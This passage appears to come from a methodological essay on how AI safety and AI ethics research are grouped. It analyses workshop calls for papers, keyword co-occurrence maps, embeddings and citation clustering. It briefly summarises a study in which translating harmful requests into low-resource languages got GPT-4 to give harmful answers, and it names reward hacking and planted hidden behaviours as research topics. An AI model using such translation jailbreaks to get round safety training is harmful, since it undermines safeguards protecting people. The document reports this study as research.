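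The list included neither fairness nor privacy, though the organisers promised to consider ethical and legal issues together with engineering. Three years later, SafeAI and a similar workshop, AISafety, opened their topic lists with the same three engineering items as in 2019. AISafety's organisers were also interested in ethics, but mainly in how it, along with explainability, transparency and accountability, might contribute to a system's safety.

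The broadest of the safety workshops was SafeML, at ICLR in May 2019. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, gives one of its main goals as bringing together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. The organisers did this with a three-part scheme:

- Specification, or defining what a system is for, covered reward hacking, side effects, preference learning and fairness.
- Robustness, or withstanding disturbances, covered adaptation, verification, worst-case robustness and safe exploration.
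- Assurance, or monitoring and controlling a system, covered interpretability, monitoring, privacy and interruptibility.

This scheme made fairness a technical problem within safety. A lender may want a model to approve people who will repay, but train it on past decisions that reflect prejudice. The model then learns a different goal from the one the lender intended, as also happens in reward hacking. ETO's later definition of AI safety included bias for a similar reason. The SafeML home page listed value alignment, fairness, privacy and security among the areas whose researchers the workshop aimed to unite "to further the field of safety in machine learning".

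The workshop's panels discussed whether the connections were real. One suggestion was that a system gaming its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for its reward function, so work on robustness could help with alignment. Interpretability seemed useful for every safety problem. Krakovna also records a warning that similar problems may need different solutions, because a fix for a near-term problem may not be general enough for value alignment.

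By 2022 another group of organisers had drawn the boundary differently. Their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and does not list fairness or privacy. Monitoring includes interpretability and searching for hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. Systemic safety means using machine learning to reduce wider risks, for example in cyberdefence.

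Existential risk, however, was now discussed openly. The organisers believed theirs was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to emphasise it, and they set aside $50,000, half the prize money, for papers that explained their relevance to existential risk. In the 2016 calls, researchers with similar worries had written about cars and surgical assistants instead.

TSRML's *Call for Papers* covered "trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning" for a separate workshop at the same conference. Researchers could now submit work on concerns that had shared one call at SafeML to different workshops. Different people organised these events, so the change shows two views of what belongs in safety, but not necessarily that anyone changed their mind.

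### Wider calls from 2023

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) first met in February 2023, in Raleigh, North Carolina. IEEE's announced areas of interest included attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them near the top, and privacy, interpretability, fairness, accountability and transparency further down. The last three had given FAT* its name. The list did not include alignment, and it mentioned safety only in an item on "securely and safely" building machine learning into larger systems. SaTML thus merged security with much of AI ethics and left out the concerns most specific to AI safety. It is also small. Roytburg and Miller collected 130 SaTML papers, about a seventh as many as from FAccT.

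A NeurIPS workshop in December 2023, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)*, brought alignment and fairness back together. NeurIPS's page for it describes the participants' shared commitment as "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety". The twelve organisers included David Krueger, who had presented a paper on hidden incentives at SafeML. SoLaR's *Call for Papers* for the second edition listed both "Bias and exclusion" and "Safety, robustness, and alignment" as topics, and its *Submission Guide* included both areas again in 2025.

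The 2024 edition had two tracks with separate reviewers, divided by method. Experiments, algorithms and mathematics went to the technical track, while policy proposals, qualitative studies and conceptual work went to the sociotechnical one. The organisers said that a paper suitable for FAccT or AIES would also suit the sociotechnical track. An experiment on gender bias and an experiment on reward hacking would both have gone to the technical track, so the tracks did not follow the division between ethics and safety.

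FAccT widened its call at about the same time. The call for the 2024 conference had six broad areas: audits, system development, human experiences, critical studies, law and policy, and philosophy. None named AI safety or alignment. The call for 2025, published in October 2024, had 34 topics, including "Technical approaches to AI safety", "Value alignment and human feedback" and "AI red teaming and adversarial testing" alongside algorithmic fairness and labour. The programme chairs wrote that the longer list served a "big tent" vision of the conference and gave examples of research they would welcome (FAccT, 2024).

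FAccT excluded work without "deep engagement with the social component" of computing, as well as work on "purely hypothetical concerns". A study of how a deployed chatbot learns to flatter its users could qualify, but a mathematical argument about a future superintelligence probably could not. FAccT thus admitted AI safety research on existing systems and their users, but excluded much of what the Oxford organisers had wanted in 2012.

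The chairs' explanation shows that the list was also meant to attract submissions. The list describes the papers they hoped to receive, and researchers may have kept sending technical safety papers elsewhere.

### One heading for safety, fairness and privacy

The large machine-learning conferences accept papers on nearly everything in the field, so their calls group topics under headings. NeurIPS (2020) had a heading for the social aspects of machine learning that covered AI safety, fairness and accountability, and privacy. NeurIPS added interpretability and dropped the word "accountability" in 2021, then added ethics and the interaction between people and AI in 2022.

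NeurIPS made its largest rewording in 2023, as a copy of the call in the IEEE Information Theory Society's *NeurIPS 2023* shows. It changed the heading to "social and economic aspects", shortened "AI safety" to "safety", removed ethics and added strategic behaviour. NeurIPS kept this wording for 2024 and 2025.

| NeurIPS call | Heading | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Social aspects | AI safety; fairness and accountability; privacy |
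| 2021 | Social aspects | AI safety, fairness, privacy, interpretability |
| 2022 | Social aspects | The same four, plus human-AI interaction and ethics |
| 2023, 2024, 2025 | Social and economic aspects | Fairness, interpretability, human-AI interaction, privacy, safety, strategic behaviour |

Safety moved from first place to fifth in 2023, probably because the new list is almost alphabetical. The change from "AI safety" to "safety" may have broadened the term, or the organisers may have thought "AI" unnecessary in a call for AI research.

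ICLR's 2025 call had a similar group, "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", but listed the interpretation of learned representations separately, as a technical topic. Another conference classed interpretability as a social aspect of machine learning in the same year.

A heading can group concerns for purely practical reasons. The 2018 FAT* call had one list of topics of interest and another that authors used to choose a group of reviewers. The first entry in the second list was "Theory and Security". The chairs needed people who could judge both kinds of paper, and presumably did not think that theory and security formed one research area. The social heading at NeurIPS may have a similar origin, as a place for work that fits badly under optimisation or neuroscience. That heading is weak evidence that the organisers saw safety and fairness as one subject, and no evidence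 that the researchers did.

For its 2025 conference, AAAI ran a special track on AI alignment, with its own keywords, such as value alignment, preference modelling and scalable oversight. Another special track, SRRAI, covered safe, robust and responsible AI. This arrangement separated alignment from other safety work, which was grouped with responsible AI.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, has both safety and ethics in its name. In a 2025 paper that later appeared in IASEAI's proceedings, Roytburg and Miller nevertheless observed that calls for papers, "including IASEAI's", still tend to separate the two into distinct tracks. They say this in one sentence of their conclusion and do not tabulate any calls. Their observation fits AAAI's alignment track fairly well, SoLaR's tracks only in part, and the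 NeurIPS heading and FAccT's 2025 list badly.

### Turning calls into data

Comparing calls by reading them invites selective quotation, so coding them is more disciplined. The analyst starts with a fixed list of concerns and marks each one as present in a call if the topic list names it or a close synonym. Introductory paragraphs do not count, because organisers often mention many things there. This produces a table with a row for each venue and year and a column for each concern.

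The table below is the author's own coding, not a published dataset. "Robustness" includes deliberate attacks and changed conditions. "Interpretability" includes explanation and transparency. "Goals" covers reward hacking, value alignment and learning from people. "Control" covers people's ability to monitor, correct or stop a system.

| Call | Robustness | Interpretability | Goals | Control | Fairness | Privacy | Security |
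|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Impacts 2012 | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Reliable ML, ICML 2016 | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Reliable ML, NIPS 2016 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| FAT* 2018 | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| AIES 2018 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| AIES 2019 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| SafeAI 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
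| SafeML 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| ML Safety, NeurIPS 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| SaTML 2023 | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FAccT 2024 | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SoLaR 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FAccT 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Safety and ethics did not merge steadily in these calls. AIES listed goals, control and fairness together in 2018, and SafeML included six of the seven concerns in 2019. The 2022 NeurIPS workshop left out fairness and privacy, but SoLaR and FAccT later combined most of the concerns again. Control was in every early call except FAT*'s. AIES kept it, but the SaTML, SoLaR and FAccT calls from 2023 onwards do not include it. The recent joint calls combine fairness with robustness and alignment more than with concern about losing control.

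Some of these marks are debatable. The Oxford organisers mentioned "security protocols", but they meant ways of controlling an AGI, so the security column is blank. FAccT's "Technical approaches to AI safety" could include control, but does not mention it. The AIES organisers added "AI safety" to their second list, but the two AIES rows are identical because the columns record concerns and that phrase is a label.

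Jaccard similarity reduces the comparison of two rows to one number:

Jaccard similarity = concerns in both calls ÷ concerns in either call

The similarity between two calls runs from 0, when they have no concerns in common, to 1, when they name the same concerns. For example, the ML Safety workshop and SaTML both called for papers in 2022. Both calls include robustness, interpretability and security. Only the ML Safety call includes goals and control, and only the SaTML call includes fairness and privacy. The calls share three of the seven concerns, so by the author's calculation their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

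Like homophily, the score of 0.43 needs a baseline. Both calls name five of the seven concerns, so they must share at least three, which makes 0.43 the lowest possible score. Picking five concerns at random for each call would give this minimum in 10 cases out of 21, so the score alone is poor evidence of a split. The concerns that the calls do not share are more informative. SafeML scores 4/7, or 0.57, against both calls, but the ML Safety workshop omits SafeML's concerns with fairness and privacy, while SaTML omits its concerns with goals and control.

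The score also depends on how finely the analyst divides the topics. SafeML's organisers listed 12 topics and SaTML's listed 11. Only four match closely: verification, fairness, privacy and interpretability. Using the original topics gives a score of 4 ÷ (12 + 11 − 4), or 0.21, compared with 0.57 using the seven columns. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same coding scheme.

A long list of topics will also name more concerns than a short one, even if the conference would accept the same papers. FAccT's calls for 2024 and 2025 score 4/6, or 0.67, with robustness and goals as the two additions, but the chairs had replaced six broad areas with 34 specific topics. Someone with a red-teaming study in 2024 could have submitted it under audits and evaluation.

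High similarity can also result from reusing text. The FAT* chairs acknowledged that their first call "borrows liberally" from the calls of five other events, and NeurIPS used the same social heading three years in a row. Organisers who reuse earlier text may not have thought about the boundary.

### Which papers the organisers accepted

SafeML is a good test of how well a topic list predicts a programme, because Krakovna counted the accepted papers by topic. Of the 35 papers, 14 (40 percent) were on adversarial examples and only five were on long-term safety and value alignment. Fairness, one of the 12 listed topics, had two papers, and privacy had one. The rest were on interpretability (five), safe reinforcement learning (three), other kinds of robustness (three) and verification (two).

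Most of the papers were about near-term technical problems, and adversarial examples were by far the most common topic, although a reader of the call would expect alignment, fairness and privacy to get equal attention. The imbalance began with the submissions, since half of the near-term ones were about adversarial examples. One of the five long-term papers proposed a private market in AI regulation, which was not on the call's list of topics.

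The first SoLaR workshop came closer to covering the range of topics in its announcement, with work on jailbreaks, privacy attacks, measuring bias and regulating language models. Some papers combined two concerns. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, who gave the best-paper talk, translated harmful requests into languages with little digital text. On a standard set of such requests, GPT-4 gave usable harmful answers 79 percent of the time. They traced the weakness to safety training that treats languages unequally, which is a fairness problem with a security consequence. Another team found that a method for making a model forget part of its training data could make the model less fair, and proposed a correction. Other posters addressed only one concern, such as generating jailbreaks automatically or measuring bias through prompts.

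## Which terms appear together

Calls for papers show how organisers group topics. Researchers' own groupings appear in the titles, abstracts and keywords of their papers. The SoLaR paper on translated jailbreaks, for instance, links jailbreaking to languages with little digital text. Counting such links across hundreds of papers gives a map of a field's vocabulary.

### From counts to ratios

The analysis uses a table with a row for each paper and a column for each term. A cell contains 1 if the term occurs in the paper and 0 if it does not, so a paper that repeats "robustness" ten times counts the same as one that uses it once. To count the papers in which two terms appear together, the analyst multiplies their columns cell by cell and adds up the products. Each product is 1 if the paper contains both terms and 0 otherwise.

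These raw counts favour common words. Take an invented corpus of 1,000 papers in which "robustness" occurs in 200, "alignment" in 50 and "fairness" in 100. Robustness shares 20 papers with alignment and 20 with fairness, so by the raw count it is equally close to both. But robustness occurs in a fifth of all papers. If the terms were independent, it would turn up in a fifth of the alignment papers (10) and a fifth of the fairness papers (20). Dividing the observed number by the expected one corrects for this:

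association = observed co-occurrences ÷ expected co-occurrences

expected co-occurrences = papers with term A × papers with term B ÷ all papers

| Pair | Observed | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and alignment | 20 | 200 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 10 | 2 |
| Robustness and fairness | 20 | 200 × 100 ÷ 1,000 = 20 | 1 |

Robustness and alignment appear together twice as often as expected by chance. Robustness and fairness appear together in 20 papers, but that is exactly the number expected by chance, so it isn't evidence of a connection.

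Bibliometricians call a measure proportional to this ratio the association strength. Two popular alternatives are the Jaccard index (used above to compare calls for papers) and the cosine, which divides the number of shared papers by the square root of the product of the two totals. *How to Normalize Co-Occurrence Data?* (van Eck and Waltman, 2009) compared the measures and concluded that these two are unsuitable for correcting for differences in how common terms are. To see why, suppose a fourth word in the invented corpus, "learning", occurs in 500 papers and shares 100 with robustness, the number expected by chance. The cosine is 0.32 for robustness and learning but only 0.20 for robustness and alignment. A map based on the cosine would therefore put robustness closer to learning than to alignment merely because "learning" is common. The Jaccard index has the same flaw, with values of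 0.17 and 0.09.

Association strength is less reliable for rare terms. If "corrigibility" occurs in five papers and two of them mention robustness, the ratio is again 2, but random placement would produce at least two shared papers about a quarter of the time. It would produce the 20 papers shared by robustness and alignment less than once in a thousand tries. This is a good reason to require a minimum number of occurrences, even though doing so hides new topics.

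### How VOSviewer draws a map

VOSviewer is a free mapping program from Leiden University. Azmi and colleagues used it for their Scopus study, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used it for their 2025 review and their 2026 comparison of safety and ethics.

Azmi and colleagues gave VOSviewer keywords. When the input is ordinary text, the program first has to pick out the terms. The filter described in *Text mining and visualization using VOSviewer* (van Eck and Waltman, 2011) keeps strings of nouns and adjectives that end in a noun, and turns plurals into singulars. It keeps "adversarial example" but breaks "loss of control" into "loss" and "control" because of the "of". Loss of control, one of the six disputed concerns, therefore cannot appear under its own name on a map made with this filter.

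The program next discards general terms. A phrase like "new method" appears with other terms in about the same proportions as the average phrase does, whereas a specific term appears mainly with a few others. The more a term's pattern differs from the average, the higher its relevance score. The 2026 comparison plotted only the most relevant third of the terms that occurred at least four times.

To place the terms, VOSviewer looks for the arrangement that minimises one quantity, set out by Waltman, van Eck and Noyons (2010), in *A unified approach to mapping and clustering of bibliometric networks*:

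cost = sum of (*s* × *d*²) − sum of *d*

Both sums run over all pairs of terms, where *s* is a pair's association strength and *d* is the distance between the two terms on the map. The first sum pulls associated terms together and the second pushes all terms apart. With only two terms, the formula's value is lowest when *d* = 1/(2*s*), so a pair with a strength of 2 would be half as far apart as a pair with a strength of 1. With hundreds of terms, these distances conflict, so the final two-dimensional map is a compromise. VOSviewer also calculates *s* from links instead of papers, so a term's total is the number of its co-occurrences with all the other terms on the map.

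Clustering uses the same formula but defines distance differently. The distance between two terms is 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1/γ if they are not, where γ is a resolution parameter chosen by the analyst. Separating a pair therefore adds *s*/γ² − 1/γ to the quantity being minimised. This amount is positive when *s* is greater than γ, so γ sets how far above chance an association must be to favour a shared cluster. If the ratios in the invented corpus were the association strengths, a γ of 1 would favour putting robustness and alignment together, but would favour neither joining nor separating robustness and fairness. A γ of 3 would favour separating both pairs.

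No rule gives the correct γ. Waltman and colleagues tried several values for their map of 1,242 information science publications and settled on 2 because it gave a satisfactory level of detail. This produced 25 clusters of 2 to 123 publications each. Maps of different periods are therefore comparable only if they use the same γ.

### Four clusters of peer-reviewed safety research

For their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023 for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, then screened 2,783 candidates and kept 383. To be included, a paper had to give the need for safe AI as a motivation and offer something useful beyond a single application.

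The term map has four clusters:

- The largest contains words about motivations and concerns, such as trust, accountability, health and society.
- The second concerns safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without breaking set limits.
- The third concerns supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. Its main problems are noisy data, outliers and accuracy.
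- The fourth concerns adversarial attacks and defences, mostly for deep neural networks.

None of the four centres on alignment or fairness, though "align" was one of the three search stems. When the reviewers sorted the papers by the risk they addressed, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the clusters give strong reason to treat AI safety as an extension of older safety engineering. They compare safe reinforcement learning to control theory, work on noisy data to reliability engineering, and adversarial defence to cybersecurity. The comparisons are plausible, but the map contains no papers on aircraft or medicines, so it cannot measure a link to those fields. The map does show that much of the peer-reviewed work using these terms deals with ordinary technical failures. This result comes partly from the search, because "robust" is a common word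 in statistics and brings in papers on methods such as random forests and support vector machines.

### Thirty years of Scopus records

Azmi and colleagues limited their search to papers with the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI". In their map, "existential risk", "superintelligence" and "value alignment" are strongly linked. Ethics, AI governance and responsible AI form another group, and cybersecurity, adversarial attacks and robustness appear as technical safety concerns. Long-term risk is a visible part of research that uses the safety label, but it does not have its own cluster in the broader 2025 review.

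The records are very unevenly spread over time.

| Years | Records | Share of 608 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2011 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 2012–2016 | 12 | 2.0% |
| 2017–2019 | 60 | 9.9% |
| 2020–2022 | 130 | 21.4% |
| 2023–June 2025 | 404 | 66.4% |

The map includes only keywords that occur at least five times. Only 12 records date from 2012 to 2016, so a keyword would have to occur in nearly half of them to qualify from these records alone. The map therefore mostly shows the vocabulary of 2023 to 2025, and it cannot show which concerns appeared together when *Superintelligence* or *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out.

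The keyword data also need more cleaning. Azmi and colleagues standardised synonyms, but their list of common keywords still has both "reinforcement learning" (66 records) and "reinforcement learnings" (38), and both "machine learning" (47) and "machine-learning" (32). It also includes "article" (26), a document type that authors rarely choose as a keyword, so the database probably supplied it. Keywords can co-occur because a database's indexing system adds them together, and a cluster of such keywords would reflect indexing habits more than research.

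A few records are probably in the corpus by accident. The 20 most cited include a paper on explainable AI whose framework has the acronym SAFE-AI, and a review of ways to estimate the state of aircraft batteries. Two such papers would hardly affect a map of 608 records, but they show that a phrase search matches wording regardless of subject.

### Comparing whole abstracts

Term maps treat "reward hacking" and "gaming the objective" as unrelated unless the same papers contain both. Comparing embeddings reduces this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model makes from a text, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists even when they share few words.

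The usual way to compare two embeddings is to treat each list as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This is the same function as the cosine for co-occurrence counts, but here it compares passages instead of pairs of terms.

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues embedded the title and abstract of each forum post and preprint with SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. SPECTER's makers trained it to give similar embeddings to papers that cite each other, so its measure of similarity already includes some information about citations.

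Kirchner and colleagues grouped the papers with a method called k-means. The analyst picks a number of clusters, *k*, and the program starts with *k* provisional centres. It assigns every paper to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its papers, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. More clusters always allow a closer fit, so the analyst needs a reason to stop adding them. According to the team's summary, *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, they used the elbow method, plotting the fit against *k* and looking for the bend where extra clusters start to improve the fit much less. The bend can be hard to locate on smooth data, which is one reason the choice of five clusters was partly subjective.

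They gave the clusters these labels:

- Agent alignment deals with systems that act in an environment, typically trained by reinforcement learning.
- Alignment foundations tries to clarify the field's basic concepts.
- Tool alignment deals with systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- AI governance covers the politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI.
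- Value alignment studies how to learn what people prefer and keep systems from acting against it.

Governance is the surprising term on this list because most of it involves no technical work on a system's goals, and ETO's definition of AI safety mostly leaves it out. However, Kirchner and colleagues define alignment research as the study of how to ensure that AI benefits humans, which is broad enough to include governance.

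The boundaries between the five clusters are soft. The team plotted the articles in two dimensions, and their summary reports that forum posts and preprints formed a continuum, with older articles shading gradually into newer ones from one corner to the other. K-means will divide a continuum into as many clusters as the analyst requests. Two articles may also fall in different clusters partly because they were written in different years, when there were different systems to write about.

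Topic models also attach words to the groups. BERTopic, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used in 2026, embeds each abstract, simplifies the embeddings, clusters them, and labels each cluster with words that are common inside it and uncommon elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the resulting plots and their VOSviewer maps only to help draw up categories. They found both too coarse for detailed conclusions unless someone also read the papers.

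### The vocabularies of safety and ethics

For the 2026 comparison, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES. The safety papers came from their 2025 collection, which they extended with papers from 35 organisations and from individual researchers.

The first step was to find words that distinguish the ethics corpus from the safety corpus. Each word's log-odds ratio compares the odds of finding it in one corpus with the odds in the other. A word equally likely in both scores 0, and words more typical of one corpus score further from 0. "Disparity", "injustice", "recourse" (a person's means of challenging or changing an automated decision) and "facial recognition" appeared almost only in the ethics corpus. Words for catastrophic risk, software bugs, backdoor attacks and inputs unlike the training data appeared almost only in the safety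 corpus.

The methods differed too. Only the ethics papers discussed involving affected people in design, or fairness to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Almost all the work on tracing a model's internal circuits or monitoring its written reasoning appeared in the safety papers.

Different words can describe the same problem, so the researchers also classified the papers by hand. They drew up 60 detailed categories of risk from the ethics papers and 56 from the safety papers. One researcher then read the titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's list and then from the combined list. They counted an ethics paper that received a safety category, or a safety paper that received an ethics category, as evidence of overlap.

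AI safety and AI ethics research highlight seven shared risks: poor interpretability, wrongly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed data sources, differences between training data and real conditions, and malicious use. The two fields usually approach these risks differently. When conditions change after training, safety researchers tend to study the loss of performance, while ethics researchers ask whether a fair model remains fair. On interpretability, ethics papers have mostly examined explanations of automated decisions that are missing, inappropriate or impossible to act on, while safety papers have concentrated on understanding a model's internal workings to monitor and control it.

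Both fields develop ways to learn what people value and prefer and to build this into a system, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call perhaps the most striking overlap among the proposed remedies. Both also work on adversarial robustness, auditing, privacy and explanation methods.

The annotator used the ethics category 843 times for bias in automated decisions, but only seven times for jailbreaking and cyberattacks. Some jailbreaking papers may have received a safety category instead, but malicious use is clearly a much smaller subject than bias. One person classified the papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they did not check the classification against an independent judgement.

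### What rising similarity means

In the 2026 comparison, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured change over time. They embedded every abstract, paired each safety paper with each ethics paper from the same year, and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. This average rose over the years. They then compared each year's safety papers with the average embedding of the whole ethics corpus, and each year's ethics papers with that of the whole safety corpus. Safety papers moved towards the ethics average, but ethics papers did not move towards the safety average in the same way.

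This is the most direct textual evidence that the safety and ethics literatures are converging, and it suggests that safety is moving toward ethics. The obvious explanation is that safety researchers may now write more about deployed systems, users and governance, which ethics researchers were already studying.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be another cause in recent years, by making scientific prose more uniform. This could make papers on unrelated subjects look more similar. Suppose each abstract's embedding has a subject part of length 1 and a style part at right angles to it. Two papers on unrelated subjects have subject parts at right angles to each other, but their style parts point the same way. If the style parts have length 0.5, the cosine similarity is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. If a common writing tool doubles the style parts to length 1, the similarity rises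 to 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5, even though the subjects are as unrelated as before.

Writing tools can explain at most part of this change. ChatGPT cannot account for any rise in papers from before its release. More uniform prose should also have brought ethics papers closer to the safety average, but they mainly moved away from it.

Other explanations remain. Both fields now study large language models, so an abstract on gender bias in a chatbot and one on a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users will both mention prompts, responses and training data. The mix of papers in the safety corpus may also have changed. The search behind the original collection ended in November 2023, so later papers presumably come mainly from the 35 added organisations. These include RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and an AI governance group at Oxford, whose policy papers probably read more like FAccT papers than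 studies of reinforcement learning do.

A comparison group would help separate these causes. An analyst could take machine-learning papers unrelated to safety, such as work on weather forecasting, and measure their similarity to the ethics average each year. If their similarity rose as fast as that of the safety papers, the cause would probably be style. Repeating the measurement with language-model papers that concern neither safety nor ethics would show how much of the rise comes from studying the same systems. Until someone does this, the rise is decent evidence that safety abstracts increasingly resemble ethics abstracts, but weak evidence that safety and ethics researchers are working on the same problems.

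### Words that change their meaning

Every term map relies on words meaning the same thing wherever they occur, but "robustness" has several meanings. In the 2025 review it can mean coping with noisy data or withstanding an attacker, and these senses belong to different clusters. Toner and Acharya describe robustness more broadly, in terms of the quality and reliability of outcomes. The review *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) discusses it under "assuring the performance" of AI systems, which it lists separately from the problem of aligning a system's goals with human ones.

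VOSviewer gives each term one position and one cluster, so it averages a term's different senses. Suppose that half of the 200 robustness papers in the invented corpus are about attacks and half are about noisy or changing data, that the 20 that also use the term "alignment" are all about attacks, and that the 20 that also use "fairness" are all about data.

| Sense of "robustness" | Papers | Ratio with alignment | Ratio with fairness |
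|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 20 ÷ 5 = 4 | 0 ÷ 10 = 0 |
| Noisy or changing data | 100 | 0 ÷ 5 = 0 | 20 ÷ 10 = 2 |
| Both | 200 | 20 ÷ 10 = 2 | 20 ÷ 20 = 1 |

A term map can show only the combined row. That row doesn't reveal that robustness has split into two subjects, and it makes fairness look unconnected to robustness, although fairness is clearly linked to one of those subjects.

"Alignment" has a similar problem. In some machine-learning papers it means matching the statistical patterns of two datasets so that a model trained on one will work on the other. A search for words beginning with "align" returns these papers along with those about the goals and values of AI systems. Even in the latter sense, the word's scope has changed. "Value alignment" was one of twelve topics in the first AIES call, and four years later Kirchner and colleagues used "alignment research" for a whole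 field that included governance.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call value alignment an "overloaded notion". In their data, between a quarter and three-eighths of the papers that engage most closely with the other field address reward modelling, which teaches a system what people prefer, compared with about a tenth of the papers that do not engage. Some of the engaged papers use this safety method to work on whose values a system should follow. Others dispute that conflicting values can be combined into a single target. Both kinds would strengthen the link between "alignment" and "values" on a term map, even though the second disputes the idea that the first builds on.

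"Safety" fails for a different reason. If every paper in a corpus contains a word, its observed co-occurrences with any other term equal the expected ones, so every ratio is exactly 1. The closer a search comes to requiring "safety", the less these ratios can show which terms are associated with it. Measuring those associations would require a corpus chosen without using the word, such as all the papers from a general machine-learning conference.

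The opposite error occurs when a new word describes an old problem. A term map would make "jailbreaking" look like a new topic. The word became common with chatbots, so it would appear near "language model" and probably some way from "adversarial example", which comes from research on images. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who classified papers by hand, put jailbreaking under adversarial attacks because both involve deliberately feeding a model an input that makes it fail. They also grouped learning from human feedback with inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour.

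An analyst can detect such continuity by giving each term a profile that lists how often it co-occurs with every other term, then comparing the profiles. Van Eck and Waltman call this the indirect approach. Suppose "adversarial example" co-occurs 30 times with "attack", 20 with "defence", 40 with "image" and never with "language model". "Jailbreak" has the same figures for "attack" and "defence", but never co-occurs with "image" and co-occurs 40 times with "language model". Even if no paper uses both terms, the cosine of their profiles is 1,300 ÷ 2,900, or 0.45. This similarity comes entirely from "attack" and "defence", which describe the problem, while the profiles differ in the type of system under attack.

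The same comparison can reveal a change of meaning if it is made between profiles of one word from different periods. A profile for "alignment" that shifted from "superintelligence" towards "human feedback" would show that the word had moved to a different part of the field. Each period needs enough papers, and the Scopus study's 12 records for 2012 to 2016 are far too few. Kirchner and colleagues' much larger collection is more promising, at least for alignment.

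## Which papers cite each other

Citations can connect papers that have no vocabulary in common. A paper on jailbreaking chatbots may cite the early work on fooling image classifiers without ever using the term "adversarial example", and a term map would miss that link.

### Three kinds of citation link

A direct citation is a single link from a paper to a work in its reference list. The strength of a co-citation link between two works is the number of later papers that cite both, and the strength of a bibliographic coupling link between two papers is the number of references they share.

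Direct citation, coupling and co-citation all come from one table, with a row for each citing paper and a column for each cited paper. A 1 marks a direct citation, where the row's paper cites the column's paper. Multiplying two rows cell by cell and adding up the products gives the coupling of the two citing papers. Doing the same with two columns gives the co-citation of the two cited papers.

Two hypothetical papers, one on reward hacking and one on biased lending models, appear in the same week of 2020 and share six references. Their coupling is 6 from the first day and never changes. Neither cites the other, because neither author had seen the other's work. Their co-citation count is 0 until a later paper cites both, which may take years.

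Coupling therefore reacts fastest to change. Direct citation is slower because a new paper links to older ones immediately but rarely to other new ones. Co-citation is slowest, but it can reflect a change of opinion about old work. If researchers began to see biased lending as a kind of reward hacking in 2023 and cited the two papers together, the papers' co-citation count would rise while their coupling stayed at 6.

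A shared reference is weak evidence that two papers are related if most other papers cite it too. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, which maps research on worldwide disasters by coupling, or linking documents that share references. They divided the weight of each shared reference by the number of times the documents in their dataset cite it, so a reference cited twice adds 1/2 to a link and one cited 500 times adds 1/500. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026), a map of 3.58 million papers, ignores references that more than 500 of its papers cite. It uses both direct citation and coupling, and 86 percent of its links come from coupling.

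### How a program finds clusters

For their 2022 brief, Toner and Acharya used CSET's Map of Science, which at the time relied on direct citation. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, describe how CSET built the map. They treated each cluster as a version of what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a research community, identified by what its members cite rather than who they are. They connected about 55 million articles with 1.4 billion citation links and grouped them with the Leiden algorithm, which moves papers between clusters to find a grouping with high modularity.

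Modularity is the share of links that fall inside clusters, minus the share that would fall there by chance if every paper kept its number of links:

modularity = sum over all clusters of [*L*/*m* − γ × (*D*/2*m*)²]

Here *m* is the number of links in the whole network and *L* is the number inside the cluster. *D* is the total number of links that the cluster's papers have, counting a link between two of them twice. The resolution parameter γ works as it does in VOSviewer and equals 1 in the basic formula.

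Suppose a network has 100 links, with 50 among technical papers, 30 among papers on AI risk, and 20 between the two groups. *D* is 120 for the technical papers and 80 for the risk papers. Keeping the groups apart gives a score of (0.50 − 0.36) + (0.30 − 0.16), or 0.28. Putting all the papers in one cluster gives 1 − 1, or 0. The program therefore separates the two groups, although a fifth of all links run between them.

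With γ at 0.4, the same network scores 0.592 as two clusters and 0.6 as one, so the program merges them even though the papers and citations have not changed.

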